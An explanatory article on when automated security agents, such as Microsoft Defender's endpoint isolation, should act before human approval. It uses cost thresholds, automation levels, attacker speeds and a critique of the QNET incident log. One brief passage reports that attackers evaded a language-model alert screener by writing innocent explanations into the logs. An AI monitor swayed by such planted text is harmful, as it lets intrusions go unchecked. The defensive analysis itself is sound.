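# Security and inventory agents that act before a person can respond

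## What makes an agent's action time-critical

An action is time-critical if its value would fall sharply in the time a person needs to review it. Organisations leave many such actions to automated agents, which are programs that monitor part of a business, choose an action and carry it out. Security agents disconnect infected computers from a network, ordering agents restock shops, pricing agents change prices, and trading agents buy and sell holdings. People are responsible for the results but often learn of an action only after it has happened.

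Whether an action is time-critical depends on how quickly it loses value if delayed and how long the organisation takes to review it. Disconnecting an infected computer may be time-critical at three in the morning, when nobody is on duty, but not at noon in a well-staffed office. A firm can therefore sometimes solve the problem by hiring a night shift.

### One infected laptop

Suppose an employee in an accounts department installs malware that looks like a browser update. The laptop is an endpoint, a term for any computer or other device on an organisation's network. It runs endpoint detection and response software (EDR), which watches the device for attacks and can act on them. The EDR sends an alert to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews and responds to security alerts. The organisation then needs containment, meaning any action that stops the attack from spreading,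 such as disabling the employee's account or blocking the address that the malware contacts. For a laptop, the obvious choice is endpoint isolation, in which the EDR blocks all the device's network traffic except the link to the security service that manages it. The attacker can no longer use the laptop as a base, but the SOC can still examine it and, if the alert proves false, put it back on the network.

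If a person must approve the isolation, they have to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. This takes minutes to hours, and almost all of the delay comes from how the organisation works. Simple reaction time adds very little, since a person needs only about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on.

Software can detect an attack quickly if it reads events as they arrive. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a network of 200 people and 343 devices, modelled on what Google has published about its own systems. The median time to detect an attack was 3 seconds. When Canale released the same alerts in five-minute batches, the median rose to 260 seconds, and with hourly batches it rose to 2,330 seconds, nearly 39 minutes. Once the software detects an attack, the alert waits in a queue until an analyst opens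 it.

Understanding a security alert can take a person many minutes, most of them spent looking up information. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes fourteen months inside the security operations center of a large university, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. A typical alert there names an outside address. The analyst checks that address against services that list known threats, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, looks up which device held that machine's network address at the time, and finds out whose device it is. Each query needs the answer to the one before. Deciding whether the alert was a real intrusion or a harmless event that tripped a rule took a small fraction of the time. Analysts estimated that a ticket took between 8 minutes and an hour by hand. With an AI helper that did the lookups and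 drafted the report, median times ranged from 7.6 to 20.6 minutes.

After the analysis, someone has to decide what to do, and it may not be the analyst who did the work. The university's front-line analysts mostly decide whether an alert is benign or needs escalation, and a second person then has to read any case they escalate. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) states that human decisions and approval workflows typically take up most of the total response time, and that the defensive action may take several more minutes. Faster analysis therefore shortens the response less than it seems to if the report then waits for a manager.

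Without a person involved, the EDR raises the same alert, compares it with a rule or a risk score, and isolates the laptop. Having a language model read the alert first adds little time; the two models that Canale timed took 0.9 and 6.1 seconds per alert. Microsoft Defender, an EDR product, isolated one workstation in 128 seconds.

In Canale's simulation, human review of every alert contained 32 attacks, at a median of 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment reached only 17, at a median of 8.9 minutes, and two of its sixteen daily actions hit benign targets. The difference between the medians isn't exactly the time that automation saves, because they cover different sets of attacks and the simulation sets the analysts' pace. But half an hour is in line with what the university's analysts reported for real tickets, and it is the figure to compare with attackers' speed.

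### Where a person can stand

An organisation can give a person a say before the action, during a short delay, or afterwards. Under prior approval, the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. With a veto window, the agent announces the action and carries it out unless a person stops it within a fixed time. Under act-then-review, the agent acts at once and a person can reverse the action later.

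In practice, prior approval and a veto window differ in what happens when nobody responds. Under prior approval, the laptop stays connected and the attacker keeps control of it. With a veto window, the agent isolates the laptop once the window closes, so on an unstaffed night a five-minute window only delays the isolation by five minutes. The defender may not have that much time, and whether people can make good use of a window that lasts only seconds is a separate, empirical question.

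All three fit on a scale that is much older than security agents. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out ten levels from full human control to full automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated the scale in the form that most later work uses. The wording below follows *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

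| Level | What the system does | Form of human control |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Acts with no human intervention | None |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the system finds it necessary | Review, if the system reports |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Review, if the person asks |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Act, then review |
| 6 | Allows a limited time to veto, then acts | Veto window |
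| 5 | Acts once the person approves | Prior approval |
| 4 | Suggests one action | The person acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The person acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The person acts |
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The person acts |

The scale's ten levels are useful labels, but none of them depends on whether an action can be undone. This omission matters because when an agent acts first, people's remaining control is mostly the ability to reverse what it did. An agent that isolates a laptop and then tells the SOC is at level 7 whether the SOC can release the laptop with one click or must send a technician to the building.

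Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects more broadly to a single scale from human control to automation, because it implies that more of one means less of the other. Shneiderman argues that designers should treat them as two separate dimensions and usually aim for high levels of both. Isolation illustrates this because people can decide beforehand which machines an agent may isolate, and keep a reliable way to release them, without slowing the agent.

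Parasuraman and colleagues had already made the scale more flexible by splitting automation into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, executing it), each of which can have its own level. These stages match the four parts of the human response to the laptop. The university's AI helper automates the first two and leaves the decision to the analyst. It can only read data, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but changes nothing. An EDR that isolates laptops by itself automates all four stages, and if it isolates an accountant's laptop by mistake, the accountant can't work.

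Older guidance differs on how much to automate. The FAA advises that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action (level 4). Followed strictly, this would rule out automatic isolation. Shneiderman, however, sets apart systems that must act too fast for human intervention, such as airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers. Instead of approval, he asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. An isolating agent only partly fits this class. It often must act too fast for approval, but it responds to opponents who change their methods and ordinary staff who sometimes do odd things with their computers, rather than to physics that engineers understand well, as an airbag does.

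*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that an accountable person decide in advance which actions an agent may take without asking, and within what limits. This "action envelope" includes only actions that the organisation can reverse within a time it can tolerate. According to the paper, requiring approval for every fast action would give only the appearance of oversight, and organisations would drop the requirement in practice.

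### How fast attackers move

The case for acting without approval rests heavily on two published clocks, and they measure different things.

The first is breakout time, which the security company CrowdStrike (2026) defines as the time between an attacker's initial access and the first move onto another system. For criminal intrusions in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls this average a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. After breakout, isolating the infected laptop is no longer enough. Theft can start sooner. A CrowdStrike press release (2026) mentions an intrusion in which data began to leave within four minutes of initial access.

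Canale's simulated analysts took 28.7 minutes, almost the same as the average breakout time of 29 minutes, so a team working at that speed would stop some attackers before they spread and be too late for others. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026), a post on a security blog, describes the industry's older target of one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and sixty to remediate it. On these figures, a SOC that used the whole hour would usually find the attacker on a second machine. A 27-second breakout would be over before an analyst had opened the ticket, and Microsoft Defender, at 128 seconds, would also have been too slow.

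There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. They cover criminals but not espionage. Before giving up on human approval, a defender would also want to know what share of breakouts finish within, say, ten minutes, which can't be worked out from an average and a record. And CrowdStrike sells automated protection and remediation, so it gains when customers conclude that people are too slow. At the company's conference in September 2026, where it was promoting a new product for controlling AI agents, its chief executive, George Kurtz, declared that "breakout time is over" because attacks now leave an analyst no time to respond (Smith, 2026, *CrowdStrike's Fal.Con 2026*).

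*Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) quotes Adam Meyers, CrowdStrike's head of intelligence, at that conference on an AI agent that ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes during one intrusion. Nicole's outlet disclosed that it was a paid media partner of the conference. The agent ran a command about every three seconds, too fast for an analyst to vet each one. Still, the slogan overstates the speed of this intrusion, because 58 minutes is long enough for an analyst to isolate a machine if the alert came early and someone was there to read it. The slogan is more accurate for other intrusions Meyers described, which last only minutes from start to finish.

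The second time limit depends on how quickly one criminal group hands access to another. The first group breaks in, often by low-grade means such as malicious advertisements, and the second steals data or plants ransomware. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident-response arm.

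The 22-second figure measures how quickly software delivers the second group's malware, not how soon damage follows. Scott Runnels of Mandiant told Cybersecurity Dive that this malware lands on the machine automatically when the first group gets in, and that this counts as the hand-off. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) adds that the second group then uses the foothold on its own timeline, either at once or later. Defenders have lost the hours they once had to clean up a minor infection while an access seller looked for a buyer. Mandiant advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent and removing the infection before an attacker starts working on the machine by hand. Nobody can say in advance how much time defenders have to do this.

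Many intrusions are slow. Mandiant's median dwell time, the time an intruder is present before discovery, rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers who obtain IT jobs under false identities. Victims found the first evidence themselves in only 52% of investigations, and the attackers announced themselves in 14%. Twenty minutes of human review makes almost no difference when an intruder has been inside for four months, because the delay came from failing to notice the intruder. Mandiant's sample includes only cases it investigated, so it probably overrepresents intrusions that went badly.

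The first alert from a ransomware hand-off looks like the first alert from minor malware, so the SOC has to decide whether to wait or act before it can count on knowing which kind of intrusion it faces.

### Too little time and too many decisions

Everything so far concerns a single decision with a short deadline, namely whether to isolate one laptop. An analyst could judge that well given twenty minutes. More staff can eliminate the wait before someone opens the alert, but they can't shorten the lookups that follow.

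Human approval can also fail because there are too many decisions to review, as in stock ordering. Suppose a supermarket carries 20,000 products and its ordering agent sets a quantity for each of them every night. Most of those orders could wait an hour or two without harm, but a manager who spent five seconds on each would need almost 28 hours to review one night's orders. More staff do help here, as does a filter that shows the manager only the unusual orders, though nobody then checks the rest.

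Volume is a problem in security work too. *AgentSOC* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that nearly 70% of alerts get no further investigation. In Canale's simulation, filtering reduced 422,509 events a day to fewer than 50 alerts for the analysts, although in a company ten times larger, one of the better detection pipelines found only about half as large a share of attacks under the same limit on false alarms. Even with fewer alerts, an analyst could not respond in time to the laptop attacker who needs 27 seconds. The grocer's problem is volume, which a faster alarm would not reduce.

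Security and inventory agents also need different kinds of veto. A security operations center would need one that works within seconds, on a case that someone is already watching. A grocer could give its managers six hours to veto an order, but most of the order would still go through without anyone reading it.

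## When acting first costs less than waiting

To decide whether an agent should isolate a machine at once or wait for a person, an organisation needs three numbers: the probability that the alert is a real attack (p), the harm caused by isolating a healthy machine (F), and the extra damage an attacker does while the person decides (G).

If the agent acts at once, it does needless harm only when the alert is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it waits, the organisation loses only when the attack is real, and the expected cost is p × G. Acting at once is cheaper when (1 − p) × F is less than p × G. Adding p × F to both sides turns this into F < p × (F + G), and dividing by F + G gives the threshold:

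p > F / (F + G)

The derivation leaves out the cost of isolating a machine that really is infected, because the organisation incurs it whether the agent acts first or waits. It also assumes that the person eventually decides correctly, which makes waiting look better than it is.

Suppose isolating a healthy workstation costs $500 in lost work, and an attacker left on an infected one does $50,000 of damage before anyone responds. The threshold is 500 / 50,500, or about 1%, so the agent should isolate the workstation even if 98 out of 100 such alerts are false. Every employee needs the central login server to start work. If isolating it when healthy costs $200,000 and leaving it connected when infected costs $300,000, the threshold is 40%. An alert with a 20% chance of being real therefore justifies isolating the workstation but not the login server.

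Microsoft reports a precision of 99% for its automatic containment, meaning that 99% of its actions hit a real attack. That is well above both thresholds, but it is an average over many actions, and p for a single alert can differ from it. For example, a login server that handles everyone's sign-ins may look suspicious on an ordinary Monday morning, so p for that alert could be well below 99%.

The software's score also has to be a true probability, so that nine in ten alerts scoring 0.9 are real. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply the same formula to the choice between escalating an alert and closing it. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating is 1/11, or about 9%. On a public benchmark of network traffic, they corrected the scores of two standard classifiers and applied this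 threshold. The cost of errors was far lower than for simulated analysts who escalated only when the uncorrected score reached 0.7. The comparison changed both the scores and the threshold, so most of that gain may come from the lower threshold.

Some actions, such as shutting down much of a company's network, do harm even when the attack is real. For these, Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, count the cost of containment in every case, so the threshold becomes F / G. Using figures from the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts, they get a threshold of 21.9% from a containment cost of $15 million, an expected loss of $92.58 million and a 73.9% chance that an attack succeeds. The loss is an annual figure that already includes the 73.9%, so they seem to count that probability twice. Counting it once would give a threshold of about 16%.

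### Adding a veto window

Suppose staff have w minutes to veto the action before the agent takes it. If the attack is real, the attacker has w more minutes, so the window adds an expected loss of p times the damage done in that time. If the alert is false, there is a chance v that someone notices and stops the mistake, so the window prevents an expected loss of (1 − p) × F × v.

In the login server example, F is still $200,000 and an attacker does $1,000 of damage a minute, so a G of $300,000 corresponds to a five-hour delay. That is about the wait if the alert comes at 3 a.m. and the first analyst arrives at 8 a.m. The window lasts five minutes, and v is 0.1 because the engineer on call will probably be asleep. The window costs $4,950 and saves $200 when p is 0.99, but it costs $3,000 and saves $8,000 when p is 0.6.

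The table compares the expected total cost of each arrangement on these invented figures.

| Probability that the attack is real | Prior approval | Five-minute veto window | Act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $90,000 | $127,500 | $140,000 |
| 60% | $180,000 | $75,000 | $80,000 |
| 99% | $297,000 | $6,750 | $2,000 |

Prior approval costs the least below about 38%, the veto window between 38% and 80%, and acting at once above 80%. The middle range depends heavily on v and disappears if nobody is watching.

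People can also veto an action that was right. Suppose they wrongly stop 2% of justified isolations, and each wrong veto costs the full $300,000 because the attack runs until morning. At p = 0.6 this adds an expected cost of 0.6 × 0.02 × $300,000, or $3,600, which reduces the window's net saving from $5,000 to $1,400. At an error rate of 3% the window loses money. The window therefore saves money only if the people reviewing alerts are awake and rarely veto a justified isolation, and a half-awake engineer with five minutes to read an alert may not meet either condition.

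The weakest assumption here is that damage grows by a steady $1,000 a minute. Damage from an intrusion tends to jump when the attacker reaches a second machine. A five-minute wait costs little if the attacker takes the average 29 minutes to do that, but a great deal if the attacker takes 27 seconds.

### Faster reversal in place of a veto

F is roughly the cost per minute of the target's downtime multiplied by the release time, which runs from the mistaken action to its complete reversal. The login server's $200,000 could be $2,000 a minute for 100 minutes. If staff cut the release time to ten minutes, F falls to $20,000 and the threshold for acting without approval drops from 40% to about 6%.

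The veto window is then no longer worthwhile, because at p = 0.6 it still costs $3,000 but now saves only $800. Acting at once has an expected cost of $8,000, compared with $75,000 for the best arrangement at the old release time. An organisation that can afford only one improvement would benefit more here from a fast, rehearsed way to undo the isolation than from having someone watch a countdown.

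Release time includes the minutes before anyone realises that the isolation was a mistake, and a one-click release button doesn't shorten those. Isolating a login server might also lock out the staff who need to sign in to release it. A separate emergency account would let them in, if someone has set it up and tested it beforehand.

### Where the calculation fails

Some actions have no release time because nobody can reverse them. If an agent wipes a disk that holds the only copy of a file, F is the value of the file, however quickly the staff respond. Isolating a computer can also cause permanent losses, for instance when a payroll computer misses the bank's cut-off. F should include these losses as a fixed amount on top of the cost per minute.

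The rule also treats each alert separately, which is a serious mistake when many errors have one cause. Suppose a faulty update makes the detection software flag 1,000 healthy workstations. At $500 each, isolating them would cost $500,000. But if the help desk can release only 60 machines an hour, the last employee waits nearly 17 hours, and F for that employee is far more than $500. A p of 0.99 on each of 1,000 alerts might mean about ten mistakes, or it might mean a one-in-a-hundred chance of 1,000 mistakes. Both average ten mistakes, but a company can easily operate with ten idle workstations and may be unable to operate with 1,000. The company could cap the number of machines the agent may isolate in an hour without asking, but the cap would also slow the agent against an attacker who really had infected hundreds of machines.

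Attackers can manipulate p as well, and the threshold formula does not account for an attacker who knows the threshold. They can lower p by making an intrusion look harmless. In Canale's simulation, a language model that screened alerts removed 90% of the false ones but also 31–44% of the real attacks, and it removed more when the attacker had written an innocent explanation into the logs. Attackers can also raise p by planting signs of an intrusion on a healthy server so that the agent cuts it off.

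### Responding only when it pays

In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (2002), Lee, Fan and colleagues criticized detection systems for trying to catch and respond to every attack, regardless of what the response cost. They proposed responding to an attack only if its potential damage at least equaled the cost of responding, and otherwise just logging it.

They scored the costs of damage and response in points, because they doubted that anyone could put reliable dollar figures on them. Taking full control of a machine from outside scored 100 for damage and 60 for response. Crashing a service scored 30 for damage and 10 for response. A quick scan for open ports scored 2 for damage and 5 for response, so the system would only log the scan. Both scores rose with the importance of the target, which was rated from 1 for a Windows workstation to 5 for a firewall.

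The team tested the rule on data from a 1998 evaluation by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which contained seven weeks of traffic from a simulated military network with attacks mixed in. They trained six versions of a detector on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. Ignoring every attack would have cost 38,256 points, while perfect detection combined with the cost rule would have cost 24,046. The six detectors cost between 24,646 and 25,776 points with the rule, and between 27,105 and 28,255 when they responded to everything they flagged. The detector with the fewest errors didn't have the lowest cost, because a few missed attacks can cost more than many trivial mistakes.

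All six detectors were wrong on fewer than 0.2% of connections, which helps explain why this rule could leave out p and take the detector's verdict as given. The experiment also assumed that a correct response prevents all the damage, so a slow response did no worse than a fast one. The rule therefore separates attacks that deserve a response from those that don't, but it can't be used to decide whether there is time to ask someone first.

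### Waiting for more evidence

An agent can wait for more evidence as well as for a person, since each new alert raises or lowers p. In *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026) measured the effect of such a delay on simulated oil wells whose sensors gave odd readings because of wear, weather or an attacker. The software correctly identified 42% of the attacks when the alarm sounded and 73% six hours later.

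The delay had a low average cost in their model, but only because the model left out damage done during the delay. They calculated that deciding at once is better if the hourly damage from an attack in progress exceeds about 0.4–0.8% of the cost of a missed attack. For a $300,000 attack, that threshold is $1,200–$2,400 an hour, while the attacker on the invented login server does $60,000 of damage an hour.

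*When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for decoy systems that catch dishonest employees, comparing designs that require more or less evidence before they flag someone. The stricter design had lower costs in 22 of 27 paired comparisons. All five exceptions used the same cost weights, 100 for attack damage and 10 for a false detection. Under those weights, slow detection could cost more than the false alarms it avoided.

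Choosing when to stop watching and act is a standard problem in probability theory, called optimal stopping. An example is deciding whether to accept an offer on a house when more offers may come. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) treats network defence as a problem of this kind. Every 30 seconds, the defender counts severe alerts, warnings and login attempts, and updates its estimate of the probability that an intrusion is happening. It gains points for keeping the service running and loses points while an intruder is inside.

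Hammar and Stadler proved that the best strategy is again to act once the estimated probability of an intrusion reaches a threshold. When the defender has several actions to take in a fixed order, each has its own threshold, and no threshold is lower than the one before it. The proof for several actions requires, roughly, that more alerts always make an intrusion more likely. In their setup, the defender first revokes user certificates, then blocks suspicious addresses, and finally closes the gateway to everyone, including customers. Closing the gateway therefore requires at least as high an estimated probability as revoking certificates.

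The formula F / (F + G) would not give these thresholds, because they also depend on what the defender may learn in the next 30 seconds and which actions it has left. A program found them by trial and error over 10,000 simulated episodes. Hammar and Stadler then tested the learned strategies on a working replica of a network with 31 components, against three scripted attackers. The strategies stopped almost every intrusion and rarely acted before one began. They clearly outperformed Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system, and a rule that acted on any alert. They acted prematurely more often against the two stealthier attackers, whose activity looked much like normal traffic.

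Those attackers followed a script whatever the defender did. In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023), Hammar and Stadler let the attacker learn too, and let it see everything the defender could. The defender now had seven actions. The two fixed rules, Snort and acting on any alert, did worse as the attacker adapted, while the learned strategy improved. Near its threshold, the learned strategy acts with some probability rather than always, which makes it harder for an attacker to stay just below it. The attacker did best when the defender estimated the chance of an intrusion at about 25%, which left the defender unsure but was too low to trigger every defence.

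The average intrusion lasted two 30-second steps with the learned strategy and three with Snort. Acting on any alert brought the average close to zero, but it used up every defence, including closing the gateway, before an attack had started. Every strategy blocked some legitimate customers, and the learned one blocked slightly more than Snort. Hammar and Stadler did not test the learned strategy on a live network, for safety reasons.

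Their more recent work has gone in separate directions. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025), Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu use a language model to generate response steps, aiming for the shortest expected recovery time. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026), Le and Stadler study industrial control with a replica of a small plant that has two water tanks. An attacker tries to reach the controllers through three supervisory computers. Every 30 seconds the defender can do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's controls, or reset everything.

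Le and Stadler compared their learned strategy with a simple cost threshold, which resets a component when the expected cost of its current state exceeds the cost of a reset. The learned strategy did better against all three attackers they tried, and the scoring suggests a reason. The defender loses 1.5 points for each step that a computer stays compromised and 2 points for resetting it. A rule that compares those two numbers leaves the intruder in place, even though waiting two steps loses more points than the reset. The intruder can then corrupt a tank, which loses the defender 10 points per step. The same mistake is easy to make with F / (F + G) if G covers only the damage done before a person answers and omits what the attacker can do later with the access gained in that time.

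On the replica, the learned strategy performed almost as well as one with full information about the attacker's moves. However, resets in the model take effect immediately, and the model does not yet include operational safety, which would limit what the defender may reset in a running plant and when.

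## Microsoft Defender: a workstation isolated in 128 seconds

Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption feature can isolate a workstation without human approval. Microsoft has published a log of one such isolation, at the direct-selling company QNET, with times to the second. Readers can use it to see how long each step took and to check the conclusions Microsoft draws from the timing.

### From many alerts to one action

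According to Microsoft, the software first gathers signals from devices, user accounts, email and cloud applications, and groups those that seem to belong to the same attack into a single incident. An odd login, a new mail-forwarding rule and a script running on a laptop might each be harmless, but they are much more suspicious if all three involve one employee within ten minutes. The software then works out which machines and accounts the attacker controls, and acts against them.

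Several kinds of machine-learning model do the sorting, including graph models, which represent the links between accounts and devices, and small language models. *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*, a post on the independent security blog trackr.live, argues that the links matter most, because they help the software tell an intruder moving between machines from a developer with three remote sessions open.

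Defender then has four main ways to respond.

| Action | Where the block happens | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate device | On the infected machine | Nearly all of its network traffic |
| Contain device | On the other machines that run Defender | Their traffic to and from the suspect machine |
| Disable user | In the organisation's account directory | All use of the account |
| Contain user | On the machines that run Defender | Sign-ins and remote access by the account |

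Containment works even if the suspect machine doesn't run Defender, because other machines running Defender block traffic to and from it. It doesn't protect against an infected laptop in a café with no such machines nearby, but isolation still works there if the laptop itself runs Defender.

Disabling an account has a different weakness, because an attacker who has taken over the servers that manage accounts can enable it again. User containment, which Microsoft introduced in 2023, avoids this by making every machine that runs Defender refuse the account. In June of that year, ransomware attackers were active inside an industrial engineering company on a Sunday evening, when few analysts are likely to be at work. About half an hour in, they used a stolen account to try to encrypt machines remotely. Defender had already contained the account, so the machines it protected refused the connection.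 The attackers tried other stolen accounts later that day and failed again.

In a second case, an attack on a medical research lab began at about four on a Friday morning. Defender contained the administrator account that the attackers were using, but staff still had to end the attackers' sessions on two servers and disable the account in the directory.

An isolated workstation keeps its link to Defender and can keep any other connections the organisation has listed in advance. Isolation doesn't remove malware or stop programs that are already running, so a program that needs no further instructions could still damage data on the local disk.

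### The QNET incident

QNET has a small security operations center and relies on Defender to handle the first five minutes of a serious incident. According to Microsoft, a QNET employee opened a malicious file, which used mshta.exe to fetch more malware from the attacker's server. Mshta.exe is a Windows program that runs scripts written as web pages. Attackers like it because it is a genuine Microsoft tool that security software may trust.

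| Time | Event | Seconds since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | Two detection engines raise alerts within the same second | |
| 09:25:02 | Defender decides to isolate the workstation | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | The isolation procedure starts | 14 |
| 09:25:28 | The workstation is off the network | 12 |

Defender spent 102 of the 128 seconds, or 80%, deciding what to do. In that time it combined the alerts, looked for signs that the attack had spread and found none, and concluded that malicious code was already running on one machine. That favoured isolating the machine over blocking the employee's account, which does little about code that is already running. Instant isolation would have shortened the response by only 26 seconds. Shortening it further would require faster decisions, which would lead to more mistakes if they were based on less evidence.

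Defender took the workstation off the network before any analyst was involved. The university analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study needed at least 8 minutes to work through a ticket by hand, so getting an analyst's approval first would probably have taken several times as long as the 128 seconds, even with someone already at the desk.

The 128 seconds don't include the time before detection. Microsoft labels the log's entry for 08:30 to 09:22 "baseline", although it describes the attack. In that entry, the employee opens the file, and mshta.exe contacts the attacker's server and downloads the second stage of the malware. By those times, the attacker had code on the machine for between three and a half minutes and 55 minutes before the isolation. The upper figure is nearly twice the average breakout time that CrowdStrike reports. Elsewhere in the same post, Microsoft says mshta.exe ran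 at about 09:23:20, which would make the whole attack two minutes long, but it doesn't explain the difference.

Microsoft is also inconsistent about what the isolation prevented. It says a "fully detonated second-stage payload" might have followed if the attack hadn't been contained. But the log entry for 09:23:20 shows the second stage already running, two minutes before the workstation lost its connection. Isolation could still have kept it from downloading anything more or receiving commands, and perhaps it was harmless without them. Microsoft doesn't publish enough about the malware to settle this.

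Microsoft's claim that isolation prevented persistence (changes that let malware survive a restart) is weaker. Microsoft cites activity in RunMRU, a part of the Windows registry, as a sign that the attacker was preparing these changes. A program can write to the registry without a network connection, so isolation would prevent persistence only if the malware still had to download something first. RunMRU is also an odd place to look for persistence, because Windows uses it to remember the commands that people type into the Run box. An entry there would fit a ClickFix attack, in which a web page tricks someone into pasting a command.

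If QNET's attack was of that kind, there were ways to stop it that didn't depend on a fast response. In March 2026 Microsoft began recommending that organisations block mshta.exe from making outside connections. That rule would probably have made the download fail, whether or not anyone detected the attack. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) post on endpoint security says that ClickFix accounted for 12.8% of the intrusions that Defender observed between June 2025 and June 2026. It also describes a new monitor that clears malicious commands from the clipboard before the user can paste them. This workstation had to be isolated quickly partly because nothing had blocked the earlier steps.

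No one can know what would have happened if Defender had waited for an analyst. The attacker had not tried to reach another machine before the isolation, and might not have tried in the next half hour. The chief information officer of QNET's parent group said the software contained the threat before it could spread, but that is the same inference from the same events.

The closest thing to a comparison is an attack in early 2024 on a multinational that ran Defender on its employees' devices and a rival product on its servers. Microsoft reports that in the second wave, more than 99% of the devices with Defender escaped encryption, while the attackers encrypted every server that had the rival product. But the two groups differed in much more than their security software. Servers hold the data that ransomware gangs most want to encrypt, and the attackers may have put more effort into them. Microsoft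 published the story to sell Defender, and named neither the customer nor the rival.

### What 99% precision means

At the 99% precision that Microsoft reports, about 100 of every 10,000 isolations would hit healthy machines. Most workstations never trigger an isolation, so a company with 10,000 workstations should expect fewer than 100 of them to be wrongly isolated.

A precision of 99% is different from a false-positive rate of 1%, though people often confuse the two. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the software wrongly flags, so calculating it requires knowing how many harmless cases Defender examined and left alone. If Defender made 100 mistaken isolations among a million harmless cases, the rate would be 0.01%. Among 100 million, it would be 0.0001%, with precision still at 99%. Precision also leaves out missed attacks, so a detector that acted only on the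 most obvious intrusions could score 99% and still miss most attacks.

An individual company can't assume it will get 99% precision, because precision depends on how common attacks are. Suppose Defender correctly isolates 990 machines in a group of heavily attacked companies and wrongly isolates 10, for a precision of 99%. A second group has the same amount of ordinary activity but a tenth as many attacks. Defender would still wrongly isolate 10 machines there but would correctly isolate only 99, so its precision would fall to 91%.

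Microsoft itself judges whether an isolation was correct, classifying each detection by combining the output of machine-learning models, correlation across its products, and the judgement of its experts. The first two resemble the methods that trigger an isolation, so they may repeat the same errors. The experts' judgement is a more independent check. Microsoft also runs new detectors in an audit mode first and then releases them gradually. These are sensible precautions, but as trackr.live notes, Microsoft has not published false-positive rates for the feature in general use.

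The post about the multinational makes a much stronger claim, that attack disruption doesn't act until Defender has "above 99.99% confidence" that an attack is under way. Read as a probability, this would allow at most one mistake in 10,000 isolations, rather than one in 100. According to the same post, Microsoft disrupts 35,000 incidents a month. If each led to one action, there would be about 350 mistakes a month at 99% and three or four at 99.99%.

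Both figures could be correct, since Microsoft's documentation gives 99% as a minimum. They may also measure different things. Defender's confidence that an attack is happening somewhere in a company could be higher than its confidence about which laptop the attacker is using. But the 99% figure is safer to plan with, because Microsoft defines it and says roughly how it measures it, and does neither for 99.99%. The post with the higher figure also states that customers' likelihood of having their data encrypted fell by 300%, but a likelihood can't fall by more than 100%.

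Both precision figures are far above the threshold for isolating a workstation, so the difference between them matters mainly for staffing. At $500 per mistake, 10,000 isolations would cost $50,000 in lost work at 99% precision and $500 at 99.99%. The help desk would also have to deal with 100 confused employees at the lower precision, instead of one.

### What people can control

Attack disruption has been on by default since at least October 2023, when Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Defender Brings Automated Attack Disruption to Endpoints* (2023) reported that customers with only the endpoint product could now use it. Many organisations will therefore have allowed the software to act by leaving a setting unchanged. To turn the feature off completely, an administrator must open a support case and explain why, according to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic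 attack disruption*. Defender then still sends alerts but takes no automatic action.

Administrators can exempt user accounts, network addresses or groups of devices without Microsoft's help. Microsoft advises against it, because attackers could then use those accounts and machines freely. By contrast, trackr.live recommends that business managers as well as the SOC draw up a list of machines that Defender must never isolate, such as a trading-floor workstation or a tablet in an operating theatre.

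Device groups have five automation levels. "Full" lets Defender fix problems by itself. Three "semi" levels require a person's approval for some or all fixes, such as removing a file from a system folder. Even at the strictest of these levels, attack disruption can still contain devices automatically without approval, according to Microsoft's configuration guide. Only the fifth level, "no automated response", exempts devices, and it also switches off Defender's automatic investigations. A company that wants a person to approve every isolation has to exempt the machines and have its analysts isolate them by hand.

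A milder option is to let an isolated machine keep some connections, such as one to a backup service. Organisations that already wrote such exceptions for manual isolation should review them, because trackr.live found that automatic isolation applies the same exceptions. An exception that was reasonable while an analyst supervised the machine may leave an attacker a usable connection when the machine is unsupervised.

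After Defender acts, it marks the incident with a banner and a tag, and an analyst can release the device or account from the incident page. Microsoft warns analysts to finish investigating first, since an early release could let the attacker resume. A new status column shows which restrictions are still in force.

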